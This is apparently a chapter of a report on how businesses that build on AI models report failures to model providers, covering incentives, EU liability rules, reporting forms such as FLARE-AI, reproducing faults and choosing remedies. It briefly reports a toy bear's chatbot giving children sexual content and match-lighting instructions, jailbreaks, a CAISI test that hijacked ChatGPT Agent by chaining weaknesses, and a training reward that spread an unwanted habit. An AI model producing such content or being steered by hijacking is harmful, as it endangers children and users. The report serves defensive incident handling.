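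It is less clear which model the repaired bear used. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that FoloToy's website offered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Despite the headline, neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. By 28 November, FoloToy said on its website that the bear ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to an AFP story in Malay Mail (2025) about the bear's return to sale. In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. Landymore mentions several possible explanations in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*: the claim was false, FoloToy had opened an account under another name, or it was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

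Opening another account would have been easy. PIRG tested the sign-up process at five providers, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The group then built a simulated talking bear on three of the platforms, each in under 15 minutes. A provider that has not asked what a product is for will find it harder to judge a conversation in its logs, because an answer that is acceptable for an adult may be a serious failure in a toy.

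### Why a company may keep a failure to itself

Gao and colleagues did not ask developers why they had not told a model's maker about a failure, so any account of their reasons is partly inference. The most common reason is probably the effort involved. When the bank's assistant gives the wrong dispute deadline, the software company can add the correct one to its instructions in an hour. To write a useful report, it would have to reproduce the error, rule out the leaflet, the tool and its own instructions as causes, remove the customer's details and find out where to send the result. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 83% of respondents agreed that a shortage of staff made it hard to deal with failures, and 74% said the same of a shortage of money and time. Once the workaround is in place, the company's own problem is solved, and the wrong answer stops appearing in the provider's logs for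 that product, which makes the underlying fault harder to find.

A simple model shows why a report can be worth writing for the companies as a group and still not be worth the trouble for any one of them. Let *c* be the cost of a report, *p* the chance that it leads to a fix, *b* what the fix saves each affected company and *n* the number of those companies. Then:

one company gains from reporting if *p* × *b* > *c*

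all the companies together gain if *n* × *p* × *b* > *c*

Suppose that a report takes five hours, that one report in ten leads to a fix, and that the fix saves each of 200 companies ten hours of work on their own products. The company that reports spends five hours and can expect to save only one, although the 200 companies together can expect to save 200. The chance of a fix would have to exceed 50% for the reporting company to expect to save more time than it spends.

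A provider that does not reply discourages further reports, because its silence lowers the author's estimate of *p*. An engineer who has sent two careful reports and received only an automatic acknowledgement may reasonably conclude that a third would be a waste of time. The provider may have fixed both faults without telling anyone, but the engineer cannot know that. The third report could still be worth sending for the companies as a group. Even at a 1% chance of a fix, the 200 companies together could expect to save 20 hours from a report that took five.

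Some of those companies also compete with each other. If one software company has found a way to make its assistant quote the right deadline and its rivals have not, its product is better than theirs until the provider fixes the fault. Reporting the fault helps the provider fix it for everyone, which would end the reporting company's advantage. This reason not to report should be weaker for a hospital, which does not usually compete on the quality of its software, than for the firm that sells the software to hospitals.

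Lawyers may object for a different reason. Suppose the company behind the hospital's assistant tells the provider that the assistant has doubled a child's antibiotic dose. If the family sues, the family's lawyers may obtain the message, which records what the company knew, when it knew it and what it thought the cause was, perhaps before a proper investigation. The message looks worse if another child receives a wrong dose a week later. How far a court treats it as an admission depends on the country's rules of evidence, but a cautious lawyer may tell staff to write nothing until the investigation is over. This protects the company less than it appears to, because the logs, the complaint and the internal emails exist anyway and a court may order the company to produce them.

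Confidentiality can keep an otherwise willing company from reporting a failure. The most useful report contains the prompt, the output and the surrounding instructions, and some of this belongs to clients. Gao and colleagues interviewed a developer who had worked on a banking application and said that customers there put privacy first. A software company that works for a bank may need the bank's permission to send a transcript, and the bank has to consider its customer's privacy. Removing names may be enough when reporting the wrong deadline, but a report about the child's dose would be almost useless to the provider without the weight, the drug or the amount. A company that chose zero data retention has a particular reason to hesitate before emailing its clients' text to the provider.

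Reporting misuse carries a further risk, because the provider may hold the company responsible for its users. OpenAI suspended FoloToy over what its product said to testers. FoloToy is not known to have reported itself, so its case is not evidence of how OpenAI treats companies that do. But an integrator that finds ten fraudsters among its 50,000 users cannot know whether the provider will ask it to ban those ten accounts or will cut off the whole product. If the business is worth €5 million and depends on one model, even a 2% chance of losing it is an expected loss of €100,000, far more than writing the report would cost. The threat probably affects honest companies most. A dishonest one can keep quiet, and PIRG's experience with the sign-up forms suggests that it could return under another name if caught.

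### Why a company may report anyway

Local workarounds have limits. A software company can block the wording of a jailbreak, but attackers can rephrase it, and only the provider can train the model to resist the whole family of attacks. An instruction that corrects one version of a model may fail on the next, so the company has to test it again after every update. If it sells ten products built on the same model, it may have to maintain ten workarounds. These limits raise *b*, the value of a fix to the company that reports, and for a serious or recurring fault, *b* alone can exceed the cost of reporting.

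The provider may also have seen the same failure elsewhere and already have a fix. Prompt notice can matter too, if the contract ties support or compensation to it.

FoloToy's case shows what a company risks when outsiders find a fault first. OpenAI, its main supplier, cut off access to its models within about a day of publication, and FoloToy stopped selling its entire range as the Christmas season approached. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have been more lenient if FoloToy had tested its own bear for an hour and reported the result, but FoloToy could at least have switched the bear to another model before the story appeared.

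### What a report does to the provider's liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it more likely that the integrator and the model provider will both have to pay when a product injures someone. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

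The new directive treats software as a product, including cloud software, but exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered, but not that anyone was careless. She can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product and also against the manufacturer of a defective component that made it defective. A model inside an assistant looks like such a component, though courts have not settled how the rule applies to general-purpose models.

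If both manufacturers are liable, she can recover the full sum from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. This gives the integrator a reason to report. A dated message to the provider, with evidence that the fault lay in the model, could help the integrator recover part of what it paid. The same message could hurt the integrator if it went on selling the product without a workaround.

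The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone. If the model itself doubled the child's dose and she fell ill, her family could have a claim against both companies. If the hospital's software had fetched another child's weight, the provider would probably not be liable. The bank customer who missed her deadline and the women the screening tool rejected would have to rely on other law, such as contract, negligence or discrimination law.

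Under strict liability of this kind, a provider gains little by avoiding reports of defects, because it can be liable for a defect that nobody reported to it. The directive allows a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while the product remained under the manufacturer's control, although member states may exclude this defence in some cases. The test is objective, so a company's own ignorance of the defect does not help it. An upstream report makes the defence harder to sustain, since it shows that a customer discovered the defect with ordinary means.

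Reports matter more after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still within its control. A provider that hosts its own model can change it at any time. If it learns that the model doubles certain doses and leaves it in service for six months, it will struggle to argue that it is not liable because the problem arose after release.

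Reports that deployers send to a provider can become evidence for a claimant the provider has never heard of. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant documents, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The provider's knowledge matters more in negligence cases, which cover many of the losses that the directive leaves out. A claimant who can show that the provider received 12 warnings and did nothing has a much stronger case than one who can show only that the model was wrong. This could tempt a provider to make reporting difficult, although a court may also ask what a careful company would have found out.

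Suppose FoloToy sold a Kumma bear in the EU in 2027 and a child burned herself after the bear, running on Mistral Large, explained how to strike a match. Her parents could claim against FoloToy and, if a court found that the model was a defective component, against Mistral. OpenAI would not be liable for an answer its model did not give. The parents could cite PIRG's November 2025 report as proof that the danger was discoverable, even if FoloToy had never reported it to either provider.

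## Reporting channels, contract terms and the contents of a report

If FoloToy had found the faults in its teddy bear before PIRG did, it would have had to work out where to report them. The sexual conversations involved OpenAI, and the instructions for lighting a match involved Mistral. Neither was a security breach, and FoloToy's own settings may have contributed to both. Such a company can write to its contact at the provider, open a support ticket, fill in a public form or go through the cloud platform that hosts the model, but it may not know which of these will reach someone who can fix the model.

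### Public forms

The most visible channels grew out of computer security. A vulnerability disclosure programme gives outsiders a place to report security weaknesses, and a bug bounty programme also pays for them. HackerOne and Bugcrowd run such programmes for others. The table describes four forms as Longpre and colleagues found them between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Form | Intended users | What it accepts | Required fields | Fields in all | Anonymous reports |
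|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Security researchers | Security vulnerabilities in its models and services | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Users and researchers | Security vulnerabilities in its AI products | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Security researchers | Security vulnerabilities in its products and infrastructure | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI's content form | General users and developers | Content that breaks its policies or falls short of expectations | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |

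A business customer could try any of these channels, but three of the four are for vulnerabilities. The bank assistant's wrong dispute deadline isn't a vulnerability, because no attacker was involved. OpenAI's content form might accept it. The biased shortlist fits these channels even less well, because the problem isn't in any single piece of content.

Jailbreaks are closer to what security teams expect, but a programme can still exclude them. Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme, while reports of forbidden content go through other channels. Anthropic announced a model safety bounty in 2024 that was open only to people it invited. According to Longpre and colleagues, bounty programmes frequently exclude misuse and content problems, and many also exclude bias and misinformation.

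Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which adds to the confusion. If people who look for flaws professionally cannot find the right address, a hospital's IT department will probably struggle too.

The comparison by Longpre and colleagues covers anonymity, public disclosure and coordination with other organisations, but not how quickly anyone replies or whether they promise to reply. Of the 12 systems, nine had a route to public disclosure and eight had a process for sharing reports with others. OpenAI's content form, the one best suited to reporting an ordinary failure, had neither.

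Because recipients rarely pass reports on, someone who finds a flaw affecting several providers may do better reporting it to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The center accepts reports about any company's software and helps the reporter and the affected companies agree on how to handle them. Its form is longer, with 13 required fields, and is meant for security vulnerabilities, so it would suit a jailbreak that works on five models better than an error such as a wrong deadline.

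### Contacts, support desks and feedback buttons

A large customer may have an account manager at the provider, who can accept any kind of report and find the right team for it. But the account manager may have no technical training and may also be responsible for selling the customer more. Smaller customers usually have to open a support ticket. A ticket leaves a dated record, and a paid support plan may promise a reply within a set time, but a reply doesn't guarantee a fix. Support staff who deal mainly with billing and outages may close the ticket once the customer's product works again.

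An abuse or safety address is a better place to report misuse, and people who have no contract with the provider can often use one too. If an integrator discovers fraudsters among its users, it can send their account identifiers and sample prompts there. It may not learn the outcome, since the provider may have privacy or security reasons for not discussing an investigation.

Feedback buttons are the easiest way for a person to report a problem. A click in the provider's own app can send the provider the conversation with a complaint attached, but a click in the bank's chat window goes to the bank or the software company. A click also gives little detail, since a thumbs-down on the answer with the wrong deadline could mean that the answer was false or only that the customer disliked it.

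When a cloud platform hosts the model, the platform's abuse desk may be the only recipient that can look up the conversation, as on Amazon Bedrock. A deployer might therefore have to report a successful jailbreak both to AWS, which can find the traffic, and to the model provider, which can retrain the model. If the deployer tells only AWS, a fraudster who used the jailbreak may lose his account, but the jailbreak may keep working elsewhere.

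In a response published with the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one developer, apparently OpenAI, answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including reports from other organisations, to identify risks. This is weak evidence about upstream reports, because the answer gives no numbers and does not distinguish customers from researchers or other laboratories.

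### What the Transparency Index measured

The average of 43% that Wan and colleagues found for monitoring after release combines seven yes-or-no indicators. A company earns a point for each of the following:

- running a public bug bounty that covers the model
- defining how outsiders can report flaws
- stating its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers
- disclosing major security incidents
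- disclosing misuse incidents
- coordinating evaluations with governments
- offering a way to send feedback and summarising what it receives

| Points out of 7 | Score | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | IBM |
| 6 | 86% | Writer |
| 5 | 71% | AI21 Labs, OpenAI |
| 4 | 57% | Amazon, Anthropic |
| 3 | 43% | Google, Mistral |
| 2 | 29% | Meta |
| 0 | 0% | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |

Based on these totals, IBM must have earned the points for both misuse and feedback, Writer at least one of them, and the four companies at the bottom neither. The totals alone do not show which of these points the other seven earned. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals differ only because OpenAI described its bug bounty programme in detail and Anthropic left out important terms. The two companies otherwise earned the same four points.

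The Index's "misuse incident reporting protocol" indicator covers what a company tells the public about misuse of its model, not whether customers have a channel for reporting misuse to the company. A company can easily have one without the other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists two public reports on misuse that Anthropic issued in March and August 2025, but reports finding no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents. Public reports like these can warn an integrator about new kinds of fraud, but they don't give it a way to report fraud it has found.

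The feedback indicator is more relevant, but it too measures publication. A company with a heavily used feedback form could apparently fail to earn the point because it never published a summary of the complaints. The scores also date from 2025, so a provider may have opened or closed a channel since then.

### What a contract can require

All 13 companies in the Index publish their terms of use and state which uses of their models they permit and forbid. Whether a customer must also tell the provider when something goes wrong is a separate matter that depends on how the contract defines the event. The clauses in the table are illustrations, not quotations from any provider's terms.

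| Clause requiring notice of | What the bank's software company would report | What it could keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Security breaches | A stolen API key | The fraudster's text messages and the wrong deadline |
| Policy violations by users | The fraudster, once the company knew about him | The wrong deadline |
| Failures of the model | The wrong deadline, once the company had traced it to the model | Errors that it blamed on the leaflet or the tool |

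A duty to prevent misuse does not in itself oblige a customer to report it. OpenAI's customers with zero data retention are responsible for ensuring their users follow its policies, and FoloToy had to keep minors safe. Because rules like these let the provider hold the customer responsible for a violation, they give the customer a reason not to report one.

When the duty to report begins also matters. If a contract requires notice within 72 hours of *confirming* that the model caused a failure, a software company that adds the right deadline to its instructions without investigating never has to report, because it never confirms the cause. If the duty begins with a reasonable *suspicion*, the company has to report sooner, but the provider will receive more reports of failures that the leaflet caused. For failures that could injure someone, the second wording seems worth the extra work.

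The provider's promises to customers who report may matter more than the duty to report. It could promise to acknowledge a report within two working days, name a person to contact and tell the customer whether it has reproduced the fault. It could also promise not to suspend a customer merely because of something the customer reported in good faith. Security researchers sometimes receive a similar promise, called a safe harbour, that a company will not take legal action over honest testing. A promise limited to legal action would not help an integrator much, because its main fear is losing access to the model. A provider could also promise customers time to correct violations they admit to, though it could not sensibly promise to tolerate every violation.

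### What a usable report contains

A provider can do almost nothing with a report consisting only of "your model gave our customer the wrong deadline." To investigate, its engineers have to recreate the conditions in which the model failed, most of which are in the integrator's software.

Providers need to know the exact version of the model, since they can change a model without changing its name. Wan and colleagues name six developers, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, that do not publish a protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which can leave customers unsure what version they are using. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know how and from where the reporter accessed the model, because local law may matter. Most of the forms in the comparison had a field for the model's name and nothing more specific.

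The settings can also change the result. Temperature, for example, controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At a high temperature, the same question can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A report should also include the system prompt, the names of the tools and what they returned. If a tool supplied the deadline for another kind of card, the engineers can then see that the model repeated what it was given.

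The inputs and outputs should cover the whole conversation. The teddy bear's safeguards failed mainly in long conversations, so an engineer who received only the last exchange might test it in a new conversation, get a harmless answer and close the case. The report should also state what the right answer would have been, who was or could have been harmed, and how serious the harm was or could have been.

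Frequency is easy to leave out and often decides whether anyone can reproduce the fault. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An engineer who tries ten times to reproduce a fault that occurs in 4% of attempts has only a 34% chance of seeing it. She needs 74 attempts for a 95% chance. For the fault in the earlier example, which occurred once in 100,000 conversations, she would need about 300,000. But suppose that fault appears only when a conversation mentions two cards, and then occurs 40% of the time. If the customer reports that detail, she needs only six attempts.

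A report does not have to explain the cause. Academic researchers who advised Longpre and colleagues questioned whether people outside the provider could tell if the training data or the system prompt had triggered a problem, particularly in a closed system. A wrong diagnosis can mislead the engineers, so it is safer to describe what happened and mark any explanation as a guess.

### FLARE-AI, a common form

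FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues propose, is meant to collect this information once and send it to everyone who needs it. The software is open source and has a public demonstration site. A reporter goes through eight steps, from classifying the problem to choosing recipients. Six fields are required, and the longest route has up to 30. The form covers 22 categories of information, compared with 8 to 12 for each of the four providers' forms.

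The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and blocks the normal submission, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The answers to the other two questions sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which further questions appear, so someone reporting a wrong deadline doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods.

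At the end, the reporter can download the report without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to selected developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The file is machine-readable, so recipients can load it into their own tracking systems, and the reporter does not have to describe the same flaw on several incompatible forms.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 to design FLARE-AI. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail, so the form has a small required part and a large optional part. The team renamed a field in an early version from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original wording seemed to make the reporter admit wrongdoing. They also separated severity for an individual from severity for society, because a slight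 bias towards flattery, for example, may do little harm to one person but a lot across millions of conversations.

The evidence that the form works is thin so far. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the unclear terms and missing "unknown" options that the researchers complained about. These trials did not show whether the form leads people to send more reports or providers to deal with them faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

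It is also unclear how well the form suits downstream companies. The organisations consulted include model developers, universities, incident databases and bug bounty platforms, but no hospital, bank or other ordinary deployer. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through supply chains, such as from a model to the products that call its API, for a later version. Filling in the form may also be the smallest part of an integrator's work. If the form takes half an hour of a five-hour report, removing it would save 10%, and the company in the earlier calculation, which could expect to save one hour, would still lose by reporting. The saving is larger when a flaw affects five providers, each with its own form.

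A good format also can't prevent careless entries. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, the system field lists OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. An engineer who relied on the system field would start with a model that the report has no measurements for.

### A report about a missing book

The report below is invented. In it, a software company called Shelfmark runs an assistant for public libraries on a model called Heron 3, and the assistant sometimes omits a book when a reader asks for a list of her loans. The first six rows correspond to FLARE-AI's required fields and the rest to optional ones.

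| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Shelfmark, with the email address of one engineer |
| System | Heron 3, version of 1 October 2026, through the provider's API, used in Ireland |
| Classification | No harm so far, no likely use to an attacker, no child sexual abuse material. Type: hazard |
| Description | The assistant should list all of a reader's loans in alphabetical order. With 12 loans, it sometimes lists 11 and does not mention the omission. |
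| Impact | Economic: a reader might overlook a book and pay a small fine |
| Date and time | 9 November 2026, 10:40 |
| Severity | Low for the individual, low for society |
| Steps to reproduce | Set the temperature to 0.7. Use the attached system prompt of 40 words. Have the loan tool return the attached list of 12 titles. Ask for the loans in alphabetical order. |
| Frequency | 11 of 50 runs with 12 titles, none of 50 runs with 6 titles |
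| Session identifier | None, because Shelfmark uses zero data retention |
| Evidence | The 50 outputs for the list of 12. Shelfmark replaced the reader's name, card number and real titles with invented ones. With the real titles, the fault occurred in 12 of 50 runs. |
| Public disclosure | None so far, and none planned |

An engineer at the provider could test this within minutes. If the fault occurs in 22% of runs, she has about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in 13 attempts. The comparison with shorter lists suggests that length matters, but it does not prove that short lists are safe. If the fault occurred in 6% of runs with short lists, 50 runs in a row would be clean about one time in 20.

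Without the attachments, she would have to guess at the system prompt and the format of the list. A session identifier can sometimes replace the attachments, because the provider can use it to find the conversation in its logs, but it would not help in this case.

### When the evidence is confidential

Shelfmark could replace the titles because they had little to do with the fault. The child's clinical details are harder to replace because the dose depends on them.

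The hospital can often solve this by inventing a patient. Its engineer writes a new record with a different name, date of birth and history but the same drug and a similar weight, and runs it through the model 50 times. If the error appears about as often as before, the hospital can send the provider the invented record instead of the real one. If the error disappears, something she changed was part of the cause. For example, the original record might have given the child's weight as 31, with the unit, pounds, in a separate field, while the invented one gave it as 14 kilograms. A model that read 31 pounds as 31 kilograms would recommend slightly more than double the correct dose. She can enter the invented patient's weight in the original format and test again without restoring anything that identifies the child.

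Redaction is quicker but can remove the details that trigger the failure. If the assistant confuses two patients with similar names, a transcript with both names blacked out will not reproduce the confusion, but one that consistently replaces them with two other similar names might. The report should describe every such change, or the provider's engineers may spend a day trying to reproduce a failure that the redaction removed.

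FLARE-AI scans free text for personal information, and it can give incident databases only the public part of a report while giving developers the full technical details. These measures help when the hospital trusts the provider but wants to keep the case from the public. They help less when a customer wants to keep its text from the provider, and a scan for names and addresses may miss a mention of an unannounced merger.

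Sharing the system prompt can be a commercial problem for an integrator, because the prompt may contain much of what distinguishes its product and the provider may sell a competing one. The integrator can look for a shorter prompt that still causes the fault by removing half the instructions, testing again, and keeping whichever half still causes it. If a single passage is responsible, five rounds reduce a prompt of 1,600 words to 50. The method fails when the fault depends on two instructions in different halves, because neither half causes the fault alone.

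When a fault appears only with the real data, the customer can let the provider's engineer examine the case on the customer's own systems, under a confidentiality agreement that specifies what the engineer may see and take away. Or the provider can send a test for the customer to run, and receive only the results. Both options take more time and legal work than an email, so they make sense for an error as serious as a doubled dose, but probably not for a missing library book. They also require the customer to preserve the evidence. A hospital with zero data retention that deletes its own logs after a week may have nothing left to show by the time the lawyers agree on terms.

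## How a provider turns a report into a fix

A provider that receives a report has to acknowledge it, judge how serious it is, match it with other reports of the same fault, reproduce the fault, find the cause, choose a remedy, test it, and tell the reporter and other customers. A report of a security flaw with a clear demonstration can go through these steps in days. When the security firm Zenity told OpenAI in June 2026 about a weakness in its agent software, OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and fixed the weakness within about four days, according to SecurityWeek. Reports of wrong answers usually take longer to resolve, because the provider first has to establish that there is a fault.

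### Sorting the reports

An automatic acknowledgement helps little unless a person reads the report soon afterwards. If a provider deletes its logs after 30 days and first asks for the session identifier five weeks later, it can no longer retrieve the conversation.

A provider can rank reports by how bad the harm would be, how many people would suffer it and how soon. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, but of the existing forms, only CERT's and Google's include that question. First impressions of severity can be wrong. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit them. It then combined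 them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). A team that had ranked the two weaknesses separately might have put both near the bottom of its list.

Merging reports that look like duplicates can hide separate causes. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes discarded the most likely next word. An engineer who filed all the complaints under "poor quality" would have looked for a single cause. Sorting them by symptom would not have worked much better, because the symptoms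 varied between platforms.

Grouping reports by their technical conditions is more reliable. In October 2025, the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team then began sorting more than 100 issues a day.

A provider can also take weeks to notice that complaints have risen. Suppose it normally receives 50 complaints a day about poor answers and a new fault adds five. Chance moves the daily count by about seven in either direction, so no single day looks unusual. Over 30 days the extra 150 complaints stand out, because chance moves a monthly total of 1,500 by only about 39. In 2025, Anthropic could not at first distinguish the early August reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an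 investigation only late in the month.

### Reproducing a fault that comes and goes

Engineers may fail to reproduce a fault because their own system differs from the customer's. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug into Claude Code. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every subsequent turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the public version. OpenAI moved its employees to the public Codex setup for the same reason.

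Privacy rules can also hinder an investigation. In the 2025 investigation, Anthropic's controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Attaching the conversation to a report removes that obstacle.

Chance is a further problem. For a rare fault that occurs in a share *p* of attempts, the earlier formula reduces to a rule of thumb:

runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

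The 2025 routing bug shows how widely the number of runs can vary for one fault. The table gives the share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers and the exact number of runs, rather than the approximation.

| Where and when | Share of requests | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | 18 |
| When the bug first appeared | 0.8% | 373 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
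| Google Cloud, at most | 0.0004% | About 749,000 |

These are minimum figures, because a request could go to the wrong server and still get a good answer. The attempts also have to be independent, so an engineer would need to start a new conversation for each one. Anthropic's routing tended to send follow-up messages to the server that had handled the first one, so repeating the question within one conversation might show the fault almost every time or never.

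Setting the temperature to zero, which normally removes most of the randomness, doesn't always make a bug reproducible. The bug that discarded the most likely word appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

The system around a model can change between the report and the test. *Provider-Side Safety Drift* (2026), an article on the engineering blog tianpan.co, argues that choosing a fixed model version freezes only the weights, and that the provider can still change its safety policy and the software around the model without renaming the version. If a customer reports a fault on Monday and the provider's engineer can't reproduce it on Friday, she should ask the customer to rerun the test that day. If the customer still sees the fault, the two setups differ. If the fault is gone for the customer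 too, something has probably changed since Monday, and the fault may return with the next change.

### Finding the cause of a wrong fee

A customer asks a bank's assistant what it costs to send €2,000 to Switzerland. The fee for her standard account is €12, but the assistant answers €15 in about 28 of 100 attempts. The assistant consists of a model, a system prompt, a search that fetches pages from the bank's price list, and a tool that returns the customer's account record. To find the cause, an engineer starts with the model alone and adds the other parts one at a time, running the question 100 times at each step.

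| What the model receives | If €15 first appears at this step | If €15 does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | The model guessed the fee or learned it in training. It might still use the right fee if it had it. | This proves little, because the model has not yet had a price list to read. |
| The question and the correct line of the price list | The model misreads correct text, so the fault is in the model. | The model can read this line when nothing distracts it. |
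| The same, with the system prompt | An instruction triggers the error. It might contain an old fee as an example. | The prompt does not cause the error by itself. |
| The pages from the search, in place of the correct line | The search returned an old price list, or the model chose the wrong passage. The engineer has to read the pages to tell which. | The search supplies what the model needs. |
| The same, with the account record from the tool | The record is wrong, or the model misuses a correct one. | The record does not cause the error with this question. |
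| The customer's whole conversation | Something she wrote matters. She might have said that she paid €15 last time, and the model agreed with her. | The test still lacks some condition, such as the model version or the temperature. |

Suppose €15 first appears when the engineer adds the account record. The record is correct, so the tool is not at fault. It shows a standard account and a transfer in May that cost €15, before the bank cut its fee. The engineer then removes only the system prompt, and the error disappears. The prompt includes an instruction to prefer figures from the customer's own record to general information. That is sensible for a balance but not for a fee. The error occurs only when the instruction and the old transfer are both present, and the software company can fix it by rewriting one sentence of the prompt.

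If an engineer adds parts one at a time until an error appears, the last part added helped cause it, but earlier parts may have been needed too. The prompt, the search and the tool can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and testing each one 100 times would take 800 runs. Ten parts would give 1,024 combinations, so engineers have to guess which parts are likely to interact.

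The model provider can't run the bank's search or its account tool, so its engineer has to work from the saved outputs in the report. If she gets €15 about as often as the customer did, she has what she needs to explain the error. If she doesn't, the difference may come from the model version, the settings or the cloud platform.

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, offers models from several providers, and its failures show how easily someone could blame the wrong company. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be unavailable in Copilot for over two hours, but GitHub (2025) found that its own configuration error had caused the outage. GitHub (2026) attributed the main failure in an outage on 13 January 2026 to its own configuration error during a model update, and the slow recovery to trouble at OpenAI. GitHub (2026) also reported that about 36,800 Copilot code review requests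 failed in June after the release of a new version of a software component. All of these failures produced error messages, which are much easier to trace than a plausible but wrong fee.

Even a thorough search can miss a cause. In October 2025, the Codex team tested its hardware, two months of prompt changes, web search and successive versions of the tool. It removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse, and found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo reported no single large cause. An outside developer later found another fault, present since 1 October. The tool was removing settings that other programs needed to find their software libraries, which made some calculations run 11 times slower. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) describes how the developer filed a report on 8 January 2026 with the cause, steps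 to reproduce it and measurements. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, after the fault had gone unexplained for 99 days.

### Choosing a remedy

The speeds in the table are rough estimates, and a provider may need to combine several remedies.

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account or an API key | Minutes to hours | Others can still use the same method, and an integrator's honest customers may lose service |
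| Change a filter | Hours to days | It may block harmless requests, and attackers can rephrase theirs |
| Revise the provider's instructions | Hours to days | Unrelated answers may change wherever the instructions apply |
| Revise the documentation | Hours to publish, longer for customers to act | The model keeps its fault |
| Train the model further | Weeks to months | Other behaviour may shift, so customers have to test again |
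| Restore an earlier version | About a day | Customers lose the newer version's improvements, and old faults may return |

Automated action against accounts can affect the wrong people. OpenAI acknowledged in a status notice that its abuse and fraud systems had wrongly limited some accounts' use of Codex. Small changes to instructions can also make a model perform worse. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of its answers. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm, but after complaints Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines one at a time, and found a 3% drop on one measure of performance. It withdrew the line on 20 April.

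Further training can correct the cause of a problem that an instruction would only hide, but the provider has to know what the model learned and why. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that a single mention could be harmless, so the problem was easy to overlook. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A reward used in its training had favoured such metaphors, and the habit had spread to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and also removed the reward, since withdrawing the personality alone would not have changed what the other modes had learned.

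A fix for one customer can break another's product because customers want different things. After some Claude Code users complained of long waits, Anthropic reduced the model's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026. Other users then complained that the model seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. In the bank's case, a provider might train its model to ignore past fees when given a current price list. But an accountant's product may need the fee that applied when a transfer took place, and the new training could make it quote the current fee instead.

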